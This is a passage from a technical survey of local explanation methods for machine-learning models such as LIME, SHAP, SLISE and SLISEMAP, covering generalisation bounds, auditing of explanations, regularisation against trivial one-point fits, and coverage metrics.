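Widening the neighbourhoods as features are added avoids this growth. Noise shaped like LIME's default kernel, whose width grows with $\sqrt d$, keeps the factor below 6 for any number of features. But the resulting explanation is hardly local, as the previous section showed.

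### Experiments on tabular data

Li and colleagues tested the theory on regression data from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small tabular data sets. Their black boxes were neural networks. They split each test set in half, fitted local linear models to the first half, and measured the mirrored error on both. The networks had trained on neither half, as the theorem requires. The widths ranged from the smallest distance between two examples to half the largest.

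As the neighbourhoods widened, the error on the half used for fitting only rose. The error on the other half fell over part of the range, because the additional neighbours reduced the local models' overfitting. On most of the data sets, the gap between the two errors shrank as the width increased. An analyst who chose the width by the error on the fitting half would always pick the narrowest neighbourhood, a mistake that leave-one-out bandwidth selection guards against.

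They also estimated how the disjointedness factor grows with the sample. In the worst case it grows as $m^{0.5}$, so more data don't shrink the complexity term at all. At some moderate widths it grew only as about $m^{0.2}$, without a sharp rise in error. The complexity term then falls as $m^{-0.3}$, so halving it takes ten times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary regression. This suggests that a useful middle range of widths exists on data sets of this kind.

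The same argument shows that the black box's test error is at most a multiple of its training error plus multiples of the mirrored errors and a complexity term. A black box that linear models can imitate over wide neighbourhoods therefore has a better guarantee of accuracy. Li and colleagues present this as a link between interpretability and generalisation, but not as a practical way to estimate test error, because the bound needs additional unlabelled data.

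### Learned neighbourhoods, averages and a substitute measure

The theorem assumes that the black box and the neighbourhoods were fixed before anyone looked at the sample. If the black box learned from the same sample, its own complexity enters the bound. The condition on neighbourhoods is harder for these methods to meet, because MAPLE's forest learns which points belong together and SLISEMAP moves points around the map to make the local models fit. An analyst can compute a disjointedness factor for a finished map, but the theorem doesn't apply to it, because searching over maps gives another opportunity to overfit. Splitting the data would help, with one part used to learn the neighbourhoods and another to fit the local models. Li and colleagues note that theorists often study random forests under such a split. When the whole data set has 506 rows, however, a split leaves little data for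 each step.

The bound also applies only to the average error over targets. An average error of 0.05 can mean that explanations are perfect for 95% of flats and have an error of 1 for the other 5%, and the person asking may own a flat in that 5%.

Finally, existing methods don't minimise the mirrored error. MAPLE minimises something closer to the ordinary error, and Li and colleagues argue only that this also limits the mirrored error on the sample. They derive a procedure that minimises the mirrored error directly, by weighted regression on the real data, and used it in their experiments. The theorem applies to this procedure without the extra argument that MAPLE needs.

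### Checking explanations from outside

So far the person testing the explanations has had free access to the black box. But a rejected job applicant has only one prediction and one explanation, both supplied by a company that wants to appear fair. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* studies what an auditor, either a group of such people or a regulator acting for them, could learn by pooling their predictions and explanations. Each explanation consists of a region around a data point and a simple classifier meant to match the black box inside that region. The auditor tries to estimate the share of data points whose classifier disagrees with the black box on more than a fraction $\gamma$ of its region.

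The auditor can check an explanation only against pooled points that fall in its region. If the smallest region holds a share $\lambda$ of the data, an audit succeeds with roughly

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

points, up to constants and logarithms, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the tolerance on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_2$ the tolerance on the estimated share. With $\gamma$ and both tolerances at 0.1, regions of 1% call for about a million points, and regions of one in a million call for ten billion.

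The paper proves that an auditor with too few points in each region can't, in general, make up for this by combining points from many regions. For any auditor and any small $\lambda$, there are a black box and a set of explanations for which the audit fails with probability at least one third, unless the number of points grows nearly as fast as $1/\lambda$. The proof uses black boxes for which a handful of points from a region give no information about the quality of its explanation. It works even with very simple explanations, where each region is box-shaped and its local classifier always predicts the same class.

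The problem gets worse with more features, as the concentric spheres mentioned earlier show. A third of the data lie on each of three spheres, and the black box puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other. For any ball around a point on the outer sphere, either every linear classifier is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball holds at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, that limit is about one point in 20,000. With twenty, it is about one in 1.2 billion, so an auditor who wanted 100 points in the ball would have to collect more than 100 billion.

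This lower bound describes the worst case, and real explainers can do better. The paper makes an exception for Anchors on tabular data with few features. Anchors explains a prediction with a rule, such as "income above €65,000 and no missed payments", that holds for most of the black box's decisions in the region, and it looks for rules that cover as many people as possible. The analysis doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP values don't come with a region.

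For SHAP, as for gradients, Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation reduces the Rademacher complexity of the set of candidate functions. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP values do not. The values at a point depend on the average prediction and on outputs at points that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can match random labels on any finite sample inside tiny leaves that avoid all such points, and still have the required SHAP values. If the user knows that the tree has limited depth, candidate trees can no longer do this, and the SHAP values become informative for large enough samples.

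### Newer bounds and a cryptographic reply

The size of the regions is not the only thing that matters, as *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) shows for explanations that predict a single class throughout a region. To audit such an explanation, it is enough to know how often the black box assigns that class in the region. A learner needs roughly $(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)/\varepsilon$ labelled points, up to logarithmic factors, to estimate this frequency for all neighbourhoods with a squared error of at most $\varepsilon$.

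Both numbers count points that lie outside one another's neighbourhoods. For $\alpha_1$, the black boxes under consideration must be able to label the points in every possible way. For $\alpha_2$, each point must have a neighbour that a single black box puts in the opposite class. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1 and each neighbourhood reaches 0.01 to either side. If the black box could be any function, $\alpha_1$ is 100. If the auditor knows that it switches class just once, and in which direction, $\alpha_1$ is 1, because no such black box can give two points the two classes in the wrong order. For the same black box, $\alpha_2$ is 2 however narrow the neighbourhoods are, because only those near the switch contain both classes. Small regions are therefore harder to audit when the black box may be complicated than when it is simple.

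Auditing is still harder in high dimensions, since a boundary in twenty dimensions has room for an enormous number of separate small neighbourhoods. Bressan and colleagues regard their result as support for the pessimistic view of auditing. They also show that full knowledge of the black box may not be enough, because the average over a neighbourhood depends on how often each kind of input occurs, which an auditor can learn only from data.

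Providers could make the task easier by disclosing more. Günther and colleagues prove that, for black boxes with bounded slopes, a gradient becomes informative if the provider also guarantees a radius within which the gradient changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance. Within that radius, the earlier bound limits the tangent's error at distance $r$ to $\delta r^2/2$. Under their definition, any reduction in complexity makes an explanation informative, so even a guarantee over a tiny radius would qualify. A user should therefore check how large the radius is.

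However, a customer who distrusts the explanation is unlikely to trust the guarantee. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) partly solves this problem without requiring the company to reveal its model. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that binds it to one set of model weights without disclosing them. With each explanation, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the customer that the company ran LIME correctly on those weights but reveals nothing else about them. The company and the customer each contribute a random number to the sampling, so the company can't choose perturbations that favor it. For neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

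This proof prevents a company from using one model for decisions and a more presentable one for explanations, and a customer can check it alone. But the proof only shows that LIME was run correctly, so an explanation would pass even if the kernel were so narrow that all coefficients vanished. Yadav and colleagues let the company commit to LIME's settings in advance, which stops it from adjusting them for each customer but doesn't ensure that they are good. Since zero-knowledge proofs can cover other computations on the same weights, a company could also prove the local model's error on freshly drawn samples from a neighbourhood that the customer or a regulator had chosen.

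## Which kinds of regularisation prevent degenerate local models?

If every data point has its own local model, there are far more coefficients than predictions to determine them. A wider neighbourhood, or a fixed radius for SLISEMAP's map, reduces this mismatch by giving each model more points to fit. Regularisation mostly gives the models less freedom instead, and how well it works depends on which freedom it removes. For example, limiting how much neighbouring models may differ can turn the one-point fit into the tangent, but a limit on the size of the coefficients leaves that fit unchanged.

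### Penalties on the size of the coefficients

The Lasso and ridge penalties for a local model with coefficients $w_j$ are

$$\Omega = \lambda_{\text{lasso}}\sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_{\text{ridge}}\sum_j w_j^2 .$$

SLISEMAP's objective contains both, with a separate strength for each, in the version that Seppäläinen and colleagues applied to molecules and particle jets.

These penalties are useful in small neighbourhoods where two features move almost together. For example, two neighbours might differ from the point being explained by (1, 1) and (1, 1.1) in these features. Relative to that point, the prediction rises by 2 at the first neighbour and by either 2.1 or 2.2 at the second. The table gives the coefficients of the two features in each case.

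| Rise at the second neighbour | No penalty | Ridge, strength 0.1 | Lasso, strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | (1, 1) | (0.95, 1.00) | (0.45, 1.50) |
| 2.2 | (0, 2) | (0.95, 1.05) | (0, 1.98) |

Without a penalty, a difference of 0.1 in one prediction moves each coefficient by a full unit. With ridge the coefficients hardly move, and with Lasso they move by an amount in between. Ridge does well if the black box is the sum of the two features with a little curvature. If the black box instead returns twice the second feature, which also produces rises of 2 and 2.2, ridge gets both coefficients wrong and Lasso gets them nearly right. The two black boxes give identical predictions at these points, so neither penalty is enough to distinguish them.

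The penalties affect how the local model divides credit between correlated features. Lasso tends to give most of it to one feature, while ridge spreads it out. For this reason, Björklund and colleagues add a ridge penalty, twice as strong as the Lasso penalty, when they explain images, where neighbouring pixels are highly correlated and the explanation doesn't need to be a short list of pixels.

Making either penalty stronger doesn't stop one-point fits. For any local model that is exact at its own point, even a correct one, the objective over a wider neighbourhood is the penalty plus any error at the neighbours. If the neighbourhood shrinks to that one point, the same model's objective is only the penalty, and the best one-point fit scores no higher. A wider neighbourhood therefore never lowers the objective, however strong the penalty. A method that chooses its own neighbours needs another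 safeguard, such as the radius in SLISEMAP. With fixed neighbours, a strong ridge penalty can instead outweigh the evidence, as it does for LIME on images.

### Ties between neighbouring models

Some regularisers tie local models together by penalising differences between the coefficients of related points. In Yao and colleagues' general form, the penalty for two observations is the difference between their parameters divided by the distance between their contexts, so the same difference is penalised more when the observations are closer. The model for an observation with little data of its own can then use information from its neighbours.

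The network Lasso, which Hallac, Leskovec and Boyd introduced in 2015, puts such ties on the links of a given network. The localized Lasso of Yamada, Takeuchi and colleagues, from 2017, adds a sparsity penalty for data with many features and few rows. In the notation used here, it minimises

$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - w_i\cdot x_i\big)^2 + \lambda_1\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}\,\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \lVert w_i\rVert_1^2 .$$

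Here $w_i$ is the coefficient vector of point $i$, and $r_{ij}$ measures how closely points $i$ and $j$ are related. The first term measures only how well each local model fits its own point, so on its own it would have infinitely many perfect solutions. The last term squares the sum of absolute coefficients for each point. Its slope shrinks to zero as the coefficients approach zero, so it can remove some features from a local model without pushing the whole model to zero.

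The multiplying black box shows what the ties contribute. Give the points (2, 1), (2.5, 1) and (2, 1.5) a local model each, with an intercept, and tie all three together without a sparsity penalty. The predictions are 2, 2.5 and 3. The objective can reach zero only if the three models are identical and exact at all three points, and just one model meets that condition:

$$x_1 + 2x_2 - 2 .$$

This is the tangent at (2, 1). A Lasso penalty alone chose the pair (1, 0) there, which ignores the second input. Tying the models together works because the neighbours' predictions contain information about the slopes. The intercepts must be tied too, because otherwise the three models can set every coefficient to zero and return the constants 2, 2.5 and 3 without incurring any penalty.

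If we add a fourth point at (2.5, 1.5), where the prediction is 3.75, no common model can fit every point exactly. With weak ties, the models differ enough to fit all four points. With very strong ties, they merge into the plane that fits best overall, which has slopes of 1.25 and 2.25 and misses every point by 0.0625. Merging does little harm over so small an area. If the points fill a square from 0 to 4 in both inputs, the merged model is $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 4$, which still predicts 2 at (2, 1) but gives $x_1$ twice its correct slope there.

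Merging happens at a finite strength, as an example with one feature shows. Two tied points both have a feature value of 1, and the black box returns 1 for one and 3 for the other. Minimising

$$(1-w_1)^2 + (3-w_2)^2 + \lambda\,|w_1-w_2|$$

gives $w_1 = 1+\lambda/2$ and $w_2 = 3-\lambda/2$ until $\lambda$ reaches 2. From then on both coefficients equal 2, and each model is wrong by 1. On any connected network of points, a strong enough tie produces one global model in the same way, which is the collapsed solution.

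Yao and colleagues use the term "phantom populations" for a global model that fits none of the groups in the data and describes an average case that doesn't exist. For example, the best single linear model of the toy black box that returns the largest of three inputs gives each input a third of the credit, which is wrong in all three clusters. For cases where a minority group could disappear into the majority, they describe methods that instead push the models of different groups apart.

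A tie that squares the difference blurs sharp borders between groups. Suppose a coefficient has to rise from 0 to 1 along a chain of ten links. The squared penalty is 1 for a single jump but only 0.1 for ten steps of 0.1, so the squared tie spreads the change over the points on either side of the border. The unsquared penalty is 1 in both cases. The unsquared tie is therefore the better choice for a black box whose rules change abruptly, although it can merge local models completely.

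Ties also need a network or a set of distances that the method can't change. If ties weaken with distance on a map and the optimiser can move the points apart, stretching the map by a factor of ten cuts the penalty for breaking each tie by the same factor, which makes the spread-out solution possible again.

### Models built from shared parts

Low-rank personalised regression, by Lengerich, Aragam and Xing in 2019, makes the local models share components. Each coefficient vector is a mixture of a few basis vectors $b_k$:

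$$w_i = \sum_{k=1}^{q} c_{ik}\, b_k .$$

With three basis vectors, local models for the 404 Boston rows, which have 14 coefficients each, need 1,254 numbers instead of 5,656. That is a large saving, but it doesn't rule out one-point fits, and even a single basis vector would allow them. Choose almost any vector $b$ and set

$$c_i = \frac{f(x_i)}{b\cdot x_i} .$$

Every local model then fits its own point exactly, whatever the black box does. If $b$ contains only floor area, the example flat again gets €3,750 per square metre. The mixing weights need their own limit. Lengerich and colleagues add a penalty that makes differences between two samples' coefficients match differences between their background variables.

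Contextual explanation networks, which Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing proposed in 2017, limit the weights in another way. A neural network reads the input and mixes linear models from a shared dictionary, using positive weights that add up to one. This blocks the single-vector trick, because the model in a dictionary of one always gets a weight of 1. But the problem can return with just two models. If one predicts €0 for every flat and the other €1,000,000, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give €300,000 for the example flat, and other weights can match any price in between. Both models have coefficients of zero for area and walking time, so the explanation contains no features, and the network sets the price entirely through its choice of weights.

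Training won't necessarily produce such a dictionary, and an analyst would notice one this crude. But a subtler dictionary can still hide part of the black box's behaviour in the weights, and counting the dictionary's entries doesn't show how much.

### Limits on how fast the coefficients change

Self-explaining neural networks face the same difficulty in a purer form, since their coefficients $\theta(x)$ come from a neural network that could absorb the whole function. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty during training. When the features are the raw inputs, it is

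$$\lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla f(x) - \theta(x) \big\rVert .$$

By the product rule from the second section, the vector inside the bars is the part of the slope that the coefficients omit. For the multiplying black box at (2, 1), this vector has length 1.61 for the ridge solution and zero for the tangent.

If the network may also produce an intercept for each input, every smooth function can bring this penalty to zero. $\theta(x)$ equals the gradient and the intercept makes up the difference, so the explanation at each input is the tangent. Without an intercept, zero penalty requires $f(x) = x\cdot\nabla f(x)$, which holds only for functions whose output doubles when all the inputs double. The largest of three inputs meets this condition except at ties, where the coefficients switch from one input to another. The product of two inputs quadruples when both double, so a network fitting it has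 to give up some accuracy or some of the match between $\theta(x)$ and the gradient.

The penalty removes arbitrary coefficients but doesn't make the explanation hold over a useful distance. For the function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, a slope of 11 at zero gets a perfect score, although the function's average slope over longer distances is about 1. Plumb and colleagues make this objection to tangent-based explanations, which an analyst can't adjust to a larger neighbourhood. They add that the penalty requires a network with a particular structure, so it can't improve an arbitrary black box.

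Couplet, Lambert and colleagues, in *Interpretable Parametric Neighbour Embedding*, combine shared parts with slowly changing weights. Their method, from April 2026, explains a map of the data instead of a prediction. Most methods for drawing such maps, including the popular t-SNE, give no formula that connects a point's position to its features. Couplet and colleagues compute the position $p_i$ of a point with features $x_i$ as

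$$p_i = W_i^{\top} x_i, \qquad W_i = \sum_{k=1}^{q} c_k(x_i)\,B_k .$$

Each matrix $B_k$ is a linear projection onto the map, common to all points, and a small neural network computes the weights $c_k$.

Couplet and colleagues' earlier version, from 2023, gave every point its own projection matrix and used a penalty to encourage nearby points to have similar ones. They now write that this penalty "only partially constrains the projection matrices" and doesn't make them coherent across the whole map. This is because a free matrix can send any single non-zero point anywhere on the map, so whether the matrices are meaningful depends entirely on the penalty.

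The new version removes most of this freedom. Couplet and colleagues tested it on the gene activity of 23,822 cells from the mouse cortex, reduced to 50 features. For a two-dimensional map, a separate matrix for each cell would require about 2.4 million numbers in total. The new version uses three shared matrices containing 300 numbers, plus about 23,000 in the network that computes the weights.

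| Measure (higher is better) | Shared projections | Ordinary t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a cell's ten nearest neighbours that the map preserves | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Share of a cell type's ten nearest types that the map preserves | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Correlation between distances in the data and on the map | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The restriction removed more than half of the local detail but improved the large-scale layout. The two maps also started from different initial positions and used different learning rates, which may explain some of the difference. Couplet and colleagues accept the loss, arguing that people exploring data usually care more about the larger structures and that more matrices would bring out finer ones.

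The first shared matrix separated two large groups of cells. The genes that contributed most to it included *Gad1* and *Gad2*, standard markers of inhibitory neurons, and *Slc17a1*, which marks excitatory ones. This division matches the known cell types, so the matrix reflects a real difference between the cells.

As with $\theta(x)\cdot x$, the formula for a cell's position is exact, but exactness alone is no evidence for the coefficients. When a gene's activity changes, the weights $c_k$ change too, and the matrices don't show that part of the effect. Couplet and colleagues found that the weights changed gradually across the map and attribute this to the simplicity of the network. They don't explicitly penalise fast changes, so an analyst who uses a larger network or other data would have to check again that the weights change gradually.

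### Fewer models than points

All these methods still allow each point its own model. SLIPMAP, a variant of SLISEMAP that Björklund, Seppäläinen and Puolamäki published in 2024, instead fits a fixed number of local models, attached to prototypes, and assigns the data points to them. According to Björklund and colleagues' software notes, time and memory then grow linearly with the number of points rather than quadratically. With 10,000 points and 100 prototypes, SLIPMAP needs one million weights between points and models, while SLISEMAP needs 100 million.

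In a University of Helsinki announcement, Seppäläinen says that SLIPMAP also "works better with noisy data". The design gives a reason to expect this. A SLISEMAP model that has drifted away from the others can match the noise in its own point, while a prototype that serves fifty points can't match the noise in all of them with a dozen coefficients. (Noise enters when an analyst fits the local models to recorded outcomes, as with the Boston prices, or when the black box itself has overfitted.)

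The protection depends on the number of prototypes. If fifty prototypes share the 404 Boston rows equally, each covers about eight rows and can fit them perfectly, like the 29 clusters described earlier. With ten prototypes, each covers about forty rows and can't fit them perfectly. An analyst who relies only on the number of prototypes to prevent trivial solutions should keep the total number of coefficients well below the number of points. Even then, a prototype at the edge of the map can end up with only a handful of points and fit them trivially.

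An analyst can also reduce the number of models after fitting them. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, start from several hundred local explanations by LIME, SLISEMAP or another method and keep the $k$ that work best together. In one version, the chosen set $S$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,\min_{i\in S}\,\ell\big(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\big) .$$

Each data point uses whichever of the chosen models predicts it best. Comparing all possible sets would take too long, so the algorithm adds one model at a time, always the one that reduces the average loss most. This shortcut is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the greatest possible reduction in loss for a set of that size. A model fitted to a single point is unlikely to be selected if it predicts other points badly, so the procedure also filters out trivial explanations if better ones exist.

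The loss in this formula is a poor measure of success, because each point's model is chosen using the same black-box prediction that the model is meant to reproduce. Suppose five models each ignore all the features and return a well-chosen constant, and each point is assigned the constant nearest to its prediction. These models account for 92% of the variance for any black box whose predictions follow a normal distribution.

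Seppäläinen and colleagues test on new points and give each one the model assigned to its nearest training point, so the choice of model can't depend on the value being predicted. On most of their twelve data sets, about five models chosen from 500 had a test error close to or lower than that of the full set, and adding more helped little. Randomly chosen models did worse. A plausible reason for the improvements is that the selection discards overfitted models.

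The reduced sets also recovered known structure. On synthetic data with four hidden linear rules, four selected models closely matched the rules. On the particle jets, four models chosen from 500 by SLISEMAP resembled the clusters from the earlier physics study.

On the census income data, however, a single global linear model had a lower test error than the full sets of local models. The local models may have been overfitted, or using the nearest training point may have been a poor way to choose a model for a new person, since distance between people with different jobs and levels of education is hard to define. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. Without the global model for comparison, an analyst would not have known that the local models predicted worse than a much simpler one.

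### Requiring the model to fit many points

SLISE makes the number of fitted points part of the objective. Björklund and colleagues first subtract the own point from all the data, which places it at the origin, and fit a linear model without an intercept, so the model has to pass through it. With $r_i$ for the model's error at point $i$ and $\varepsilon$ for the largest error the analyst will tolerate, the model minimises

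$$\sum_{i:\,|r_i|\le\varepsilon}\Big(\frac{r_i^2}{n} - \varepsilon^2\Big) + \lambda_1\sum_j|\alpha_j| + \lambda_2\sum_j\alpha_j^2 .$$

Only points within the tolerance enter the first sum, and each lowers the loss by nearly $\varepsilon^2$ or more. Their squared errors add at most $\varepsilon^2$ in total, because they are divided by $n$. Without the penalties, a model that fits more points therefore always does at least as well as one that fits fewer points more closely, and the size of the errors affects the ranking only between subsets with the same number of points.

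Finding the best subset exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. SLISE starts with a softened version of the problem that has a single optimum, then sharpens the boundary of the subset in small steps, starting each step from the previous solution. Repeated runs gave consistent explanations except on a small data set about cars and on images of handwritten digits. Björklund and colleagues attribute these exceptions to having few data points relative to features.

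The same shortage also weakens the safeguard. A model with $d$ coefficients can pass through the point being explained and, in general, $d$ others, whatever the black box predicts there. The car data have 32 rows and ten features, so a model without a Lasso penalty can fit eleven cars whatever their predictions. Björklund and colleagues set the tolerance so that a linear model for the whole data set fits about half the rows, which would be sixteen cars, only five more. With thousands of rows, the points that a model can always fit hardly matter. The Lasso penalty also helps, because a model with three non-zero coefficients can generally be sure of fitting only three points besides the one being explained. An analyst can also shuffle the predictions and run SLISE again to see how large a subset it finds when the predictions are unrelated to the features.

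SLISE doesn't require the points it fits to be close to the one it explains. For the rippled line $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$, a line with slope 1 fits every point within a tolerance of 0.1, although the slope at zero is 6. A smaller tolerance would make the explanation more local. But if the black box applies a separate rule to a small group of flats, the largest subset SLISE can fit may consist mostly of other flats that happen to lie on the same plane.

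Björklund and colleagues tested a SLISE explanation which indicated that a neural network recognises a handwritten 2 largely by the horizontal stroke at the bottom. They drew an image containing only such a stroke, and the network classified it as a 2 with a probability of 66.3%. The next most probable digit was 6, at 25.5%. A one-point fit could have predicted this only by luck. However, the test covers a single digit, and they designed it after seeing the explanation.

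In a broader test, Björklund and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction moved. SLISE performed about as well as LIME and SHAP overall. On images of particle jets, it was the only method that consistently found the right features. They attribute the other methods' failure to the replacement pixels, because grey isn't a neutral value in these images and changing a pixel amounts to adding or altering particles. Replacing Lasso with SLISE inside LIME also improved the results. This comparison isolates the effect of the objective better than the others because both versions used the same artificial samples.

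### Training the black box to be easier to explain

The remaining option is to change the black box. ExpO (explanation-based optimisation), by Plumb and colleagues, adds a term to the loss of a model during its training:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathcal L(f,x_i,y_i) + \gamma\,\mathcal R(f,N_{x_i})\Big) .$$

$\mathcal L$ is the prediction error, and $\mathcal R$ measures how poorly a linear model approximates the black box in a neighbourhood $N_{x_i}$ of each training point $x_i$. To compute $\mathcal R$, the algorithm samples points around $x_i$, gets the black box's predictions for them, fits a linear model to those predictions by least squares and computes the mean squared error of the fit. Training adjusts the black box to reduce both errors.

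The ExpO term penalises only the behaviour of the black box that a linear explanation can't reproduce, so a steep but linear function incurs no penalty. A penalty on steepness, by contrast, would penalise a model that multiplies floor area by 2,000.

Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression data sets from the UCI repository and one medical classification task. Explanation error fell by at least 25% on all of them, and predictions became slightly more accurate on average. Making the black box flat would have ruined its predictions, so flattening alone did not produce these gains. ExpO also improved MAPLE's explanations, which is better evidence than the improvement for LIME because training had not used MAPLE's neighbourhoods. An analyst can make the black box still easier to explain by increasing $\gamma$, with some loss of accuracy.

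The number of samples per neighbourhood has to grow with the number of features, so the computation for each fit grows with the cube of the number of features. Plumb and colleagues therefore also propose a faster version that varies one randomly chosen feature at a time. It can smooth out kinks along single features but can't discourage interactions between them. For example, the multiplying black box is linear in $x_1$ when $x_2$ is fixed, and vice versa, so its penalty is zero everywhere, even though a linear explanation still fails when both inputs change together.

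For images, where single pixels mean little, Plumb and colleagues use a different regularisation term, which penalises any change in the black box's output across the neighbourhood. On handwritten digits, it made the explanations more stable by orders of magnitude. They measure stability by the squared difference between explanations at neighbouring points, which depends on the scale of the explanations. If training makes all the slopes ten times smaller and nobody rescales the explanations, the measure improves a hundredfold even though the relative importance of the pixels varies as much as before.

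ExpO can't help someone who has to explain a model already in use, such as an applicant or an outside auditor, because it produces a different model with different predictions. It also doesn't replace the other safeguards. A linear model can accurately approximate a smoother black box over a wider neighbourhood, but an explainer that fits only one point still has a single equation for all its coefficients.

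## How do coverage tests show whether a local model generalises?

A wide neighbourhood and a well-chosen penalty make it likelier that a local model holds beyond its own point, but they don't prove it. The direct check is to apply the model to other data points and count how many it predicts well. Björklund and colleagues include this count, called coverage, in their tests of SLISEMAP because trivial solutions would otherwise be easy to find. Let $\ell_0$ be a threshold below which a loss counts as small. Over all $n$ data points, coverage is

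$$C_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\ell(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)) < \ell_0\big],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the loss is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Over the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point it is

$$C_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\mathbf 1\big[\ell(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)) < \ell_0\big].$$

Higher is better for both. Unlike an average error, coverage does not depend on how large a miss is. If a local model gets the prices of nine flats exactly right and prices the tenth a million euros too high, its coverage is 0.9 but its average error is 100,000 euros.

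For the multiplying black box, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, we can work out two local models by hand at each of the four points (2, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 1.5) and (2.5, 1.5). The first is the exact one-point fit with the smallest L1 norm, which uses only the first input and is $x_1$ for the first two points and $1.5x_1$ for the last two. The second is the tangent at each point. All eight models have zero error at their own points.

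| Errors below this count as small | Coverage of the one-point fits | Coverage of the tangents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Unlike the own-point error, coverage separates the two sets of models, but only if the threshold is sensible. Part of each score is automatic because every model covers its own point. Excluding those points changes the first row to 0.33 and 0.67.

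For SLISEMAP, Björklund and colleagues fit one global model to all the points and set the threshold $\ell_0$ to the 0.3 quantile of its losses, so that 30% of them fall below it. The global model therefore has a coverage of 0.30, which can serve as a baseline for any local method. If the global model's errors are roughly normal, a prediction counts as good when the size of its error is less than about 0.39 times their standard deviation.

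### What "coverage" means for rules

The same word has another meaning in work on rule-based explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction with a rule that is sufficient for it. For the review "This movie is not bad", the rule is that the words "not" and "bad" both appear, in which case the network nearly always predicts a positive sentiment. The coverage of a rule $A$ is the probability that it applies to a random variation $z$ of the input:

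$$\text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[A(z)\big],$$

where $A(z)$ is 1 if $z$ meets the rule's conditions and 0 otherwise. How often the rule gives the right answer is a separate quantity, its precision, which has to be at least 0.95 in their examples. The algorithm starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time until the precision is high enough, and prefers rules with high coverage. The empty rule applies to everything, so it has a coverage of 1 and explains nothing.

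To compare a rule with a linear model, an analyst would have to multiply the rule's coverage by its precision. For example, a rule that applies to 20% of the samples and is right for 95% of those predicts 19% of all samples correctly.

A clear advantage of a rule is that readers can see where it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that linear explanations leave this unclear. In their example, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in one sentence, and a reader who applied that weight to a second sentence would be wrong. A measured coverage of 0.35 doesn't solve this problem, because it gives the share of points that a linear model predicts well without identifying them.

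Li, Cummings and Mintz, whose 2022 method Seppäläinen and colleagues use for comparison, use another definition of coverage: the number of training points within a set distance of an explained point. That number doesn't depend on accuracy, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without its definition.

### SLISEMAP's comparison

Björklund and colleagues compared local explanation methods on four black boxes: a support vector machine for Boston house prices, random forests for air quality and for spam, and gradient-boosted trees for Higgs, a set of simulated particle collisions. They used 404 rows of the Boston data and 1,000 rows of each other dataset. Each cell of the table gives the own-point fidelity error (lower is better), then the coverage over all points (higher is better).

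| Method | Boston | Air Quality | Spam | Higgs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.00 / 0.13 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.24 |
| LIME | 0.26 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.09 | 3.08 / 0.20 | 0.85 / 0.27 |
| LIME without brackets | 0.16 / 0.21 | 0.09 / 0.26 | 9.56 / 0.09 | 1.34 / 0.27 |
| SLISEMAP | 0.00 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.26 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.05 / 0.28 |
| SLISE | 0.00 / 0.46 | 0.00 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.57 | 0.00 / 0.41 |
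| One global linear model | 0.11 / 0.30 | 0.08 / 0.30 | 3.10 / 0.30 | 1.19 / 0.30 |

SHAP reproduces the black box almost perfectly at the points it explains, but has the lowest coverage on Boston and Air Quality. On Boston, an average SHAP explanation closely predicts 13% of the districts, less than half as many as a single linear model for the whole data set. SHAP would rank level with SLISE if the methods were compared only by their error at the explained points, but SLISE's coverage is 1.7 to 4.4 times as high.

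Björklund and colleagues attribute the low coverage of SHAP and LIME to their synthetic neighbourhoods, which make it harder for the local models to generalise to real data. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the neighbourhoods, because the methods also differ in their objectives.

SLISE's lead comes partly from the design of the test. SLISE searches for the model that fits the most points within a tolerance, and Björklund and colleagues set that tolerance to the threshold they then used to measure coverage. They also measured coverage on the rows SLISE had fitted. The scores show that SLISE's search works as intended and that a single linear model through a given point can often fit a third to a half of the data, but they don't show how many new points the same model would fit.

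SLISEMAP beats the global model on Boston, but its coverage is below 0.30 on the other three data sets. Whether this is a poor result for a method meant to generalise depends on what a local model should cover.

### Is it fair to ask for coverage?

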